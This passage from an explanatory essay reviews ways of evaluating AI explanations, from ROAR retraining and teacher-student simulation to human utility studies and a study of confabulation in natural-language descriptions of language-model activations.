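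ROAR's weakest premise is again the first, because the network being tested isn't the one that the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to compare its own explanations, points out that the test indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model. For example, a faithful explanation of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark ranks the watermark first, so ROAR deletes it from every photograph. The new network then learns to recognise horses by their shape, and its accuracy hardly changes, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a low score.

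Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't cover the case where accuracy doesn't fall, which means either that the explanation was wrong or that the same information was available elsewhere in the image. They therefore recommend deleting pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur once the last copy of the information was deleted.

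They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so an entirely wrong ranking scored well on the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone. Retraining thus corrects a real error of the ordinary deletion test, but it measures how informative the features are in the data, rather than how much the original network relies on them.

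### Teaching a student with explanations

In a teaching test, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions, including the mistaken ones. The test therefore stays closer to the explained model than ROAR does.

*Evaluating Explanations* trains one student model on examples of a teacher model's predictions and another on the same examples with explanations added. Both students then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs. The value of the explanations is measured by how much more accurately the second student predicts than the first.

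The students get no explanations in this final test. Suppose the teacher classifies film reviews and its "explanations" are only the class it predicted. A student that saw them during the test would score 100 per cent. They don't help during training, because the student already has the teacher's prediction for every training example. Withholding explanations for the test items therefore prevents the predicted class from leaking through them, as it did into the document summary vectors.

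This design can also give faithful explanations a high score where a test against the true labels would give them a low one. In the earlier example, a teacher had learned to call a review positive if it contained the word "movie". A student can't tell from a handful of examples whether the teacher relies on "movie" or on "like". It will correctly predict that the teacher calls "a dull movie" positive if the explanations point to "movie", but will probably get this wrong if they point to "like". Without explanations, a student would need many more examples to find out which word matters, which suggests that the test works best when training data are scarce.

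*Evaluating Explanations* tried two ways to pass on an explanation to a student model. The student either learned to output the explanation as an additional task or was penalized when its own attention weights differed from the explanation. Both helped, but the attention penalty helped more, especially with small training sets. Of the methods for producing explanations, the teacher's attention weights helped most. The differences between methods were moderately to highly consistent across set-ups. Explanations written by people were also valuable.

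The third premise is the weakest here, because the student's score depends on how well it can use an explanation as well as on the explanation's quality. Attention weights are a doubtful account of what a network does, as the work on language-model rewards showed. They may have ranked first partly because the student has attention weights of its own and can use explanations in that form. A more faithful explanation in a less convenient form could score lower. The student might also learn something about the task in general from an explanation, such as which words tend to matter in film reviews, even if the explanation doesn't describe what this teacher did.

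A student sometimes gains nothing even from good explanations. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) examines explanations that people write for why an example has its label. In one illustration, the question is how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie, and the explanation is that the cities are 400 kilometres apart by road and a car averaging 50 kilometres an hour would take about 8 hours. This reveals the answer when attached to the question itself, but a model that sees it attached to an earlier example can still learn a method for similar questions, unless it has already learned that method.

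Hase and Bansal tested the second use. For each new input, one model retrieved explanations written for earlier examples and passed them to a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. On an artificial task they designed, accuracy rose above 95 per cent, while models without explanations stayed below 65 per cent. On three existing datasets with human explanations, retrieval brought no improvement. They suggest that these datasets fail to meet at least one of six conditions they had found necessary on the artificial task. They also reviewed studies in which a model learned to write natural-language explanations as an extra task, and note that none found that this improved performance on the original task.

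A large language model may already have the information in an explanation, or may infer the task from the input alone. So if a student model does equally well with and without explanations, the explanations could be bad, or the student may not have needed them. The ConSim test had a similar problem with text classifiers, because the simulators could predict many of the classifiers' outputs from the class names alone.

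### Answering questions from the explanation alone

People can take the student's place. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend giving everyone the same task and withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. In an experiment they cite, participants used a classifier to help them identify trees from a picture of a single leaf. Participants without explanations did about as well as the classifier on its own, which Davis and colleagues take as a sign that these participants trusted the classifier too much. Participants with explanations did better than both. Davis and colleagues argue that explanations have no intrinsic value, so researchers should measure how useful they are.

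A study of verbal explanations shows what such a measure can overlook. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer after reading a given token. One network, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, both scaled to length 1, the verbalizer's reward is

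r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

So the verbalizer is trained to do well on an indirect evaluation, in which the second task is to rebuild the activation from the text.

Lek and colleagues then used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, to judge the descriptions in separate roles. As a reader, it saw a description and a multiple-choice question, but not the text that the explained model had been reading. It answered 1,344 questions about properties of that text, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. For 500 other texts, it had to pick the true continuation from ten candidates. In another 248 cases, it predicted whether the explained model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.

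In another role, DeepSeek also received the original text. It split each description into single claims and checked whether the text supported them. Lek and colleagues define assertion risk as the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support.

With the autoencoders Anthropic had released for four open models, the reader answered 79.4 to 85.7 per cent of the questions about the text correctly and picked the true continuation in 96.6 to 99.0 per cent of cases. But the assertion risk, the share of claims in the descriptions that had no support in the text, was between 76.3 and 92.6 per cent.

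One of their examples suggests how this can happen. The text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description mentioned a person's "actual full name" but gave invented names, first Kristopher Ellis and later Tracy Ellzell. A reader could still tell that the passage is about somebody's real name, which would be enough to identify its topic and probably its continuation.

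A reader might be able to answer multiple-choice questions of this kind from only the gist of a text, so Lek and colleagues also built a harder test. They paired 658 texts with closely related ones and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. They then divided the probability that the reader gave to the right answer when it had the right description by the probability it gave when it had the other text's description. Before reconstruction training, the average logarithm of this ratio was between 0.6 and 1.1, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 2 to 3. Within a few hundred updates it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, or a typical ratio of about 3 to 11. The descriptions therefore came to contain details specific to their text.

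Most of the increase came from the reader doing worse with the wrong description, and a smaller part came from the reader doing better with the right one. This difference follows largely from the logarithm, so it is less suspicious than it sounds. If a description raises the reader's probability for its own text's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. Given the same description for the other text, the reader assigns only 0.2 to the right answer, and the loss is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92.

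As the descriptions became more informative, they also became less reliable. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models and tracked an index that combines assertion risk with the number of writing defects. Over the course of training, the index correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so an invented detail that helps the reconstructor earns as much reward as a correct one.

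They traced another limitation to the squared error. Suppose an activation can point left, right, up or down with equal probability, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average out to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the noisy copy usually shows which of the two directions is more likely.

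The table compares autoencoders for the three language models on which Lek and colleagues repeated the training. Where Anthropic had released an autoencoder for the same model, the table includes it. All figures are percentages.

| Explained model | Training | Questions about the text | Choice of continuation | Assertion risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | released by Anthropic | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
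| Qwen2.5-7B | squared error, repeated | 79.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | released by Anthropic | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | squared error, repeated | 84.2 | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | squared error, repeated | 77.5 | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 72.8 |

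For each model, the two utility scores stay within 1.4 points across training methods, while assertion risk varies by up to 22 points. Judging these descriptions only by how well a reader could answer questions would make the methods look equally good. The first premise fails here because a reader can answer the questions correctly even when the description's claims are false.

The questions are also more about the text than the model. A reader could answer most of them from a description that only paraphrased the text and left out how the model uses it. Lek and colleagues cite a stricter test, CHIVE, which measures whether a description helps predict the model's behaviour beyond what the original text reveals.

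Support in the text also differs from faithfulness to the activation. An activation may encode a false guess about the person's name, and a description that reported this guess would be faithful but unsupported. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could also add a true statement from its own knowledge that the activation doesn't contain. Lek and colleagues say that their support scores don't measure how well a description captures the model's internal computation, and they exclude claims about hidden computation from the count. They also rely on a single language model for all the judging. Still, the invented names in the example are hard to defend as faithful reports, because the description contradicts itself about them.
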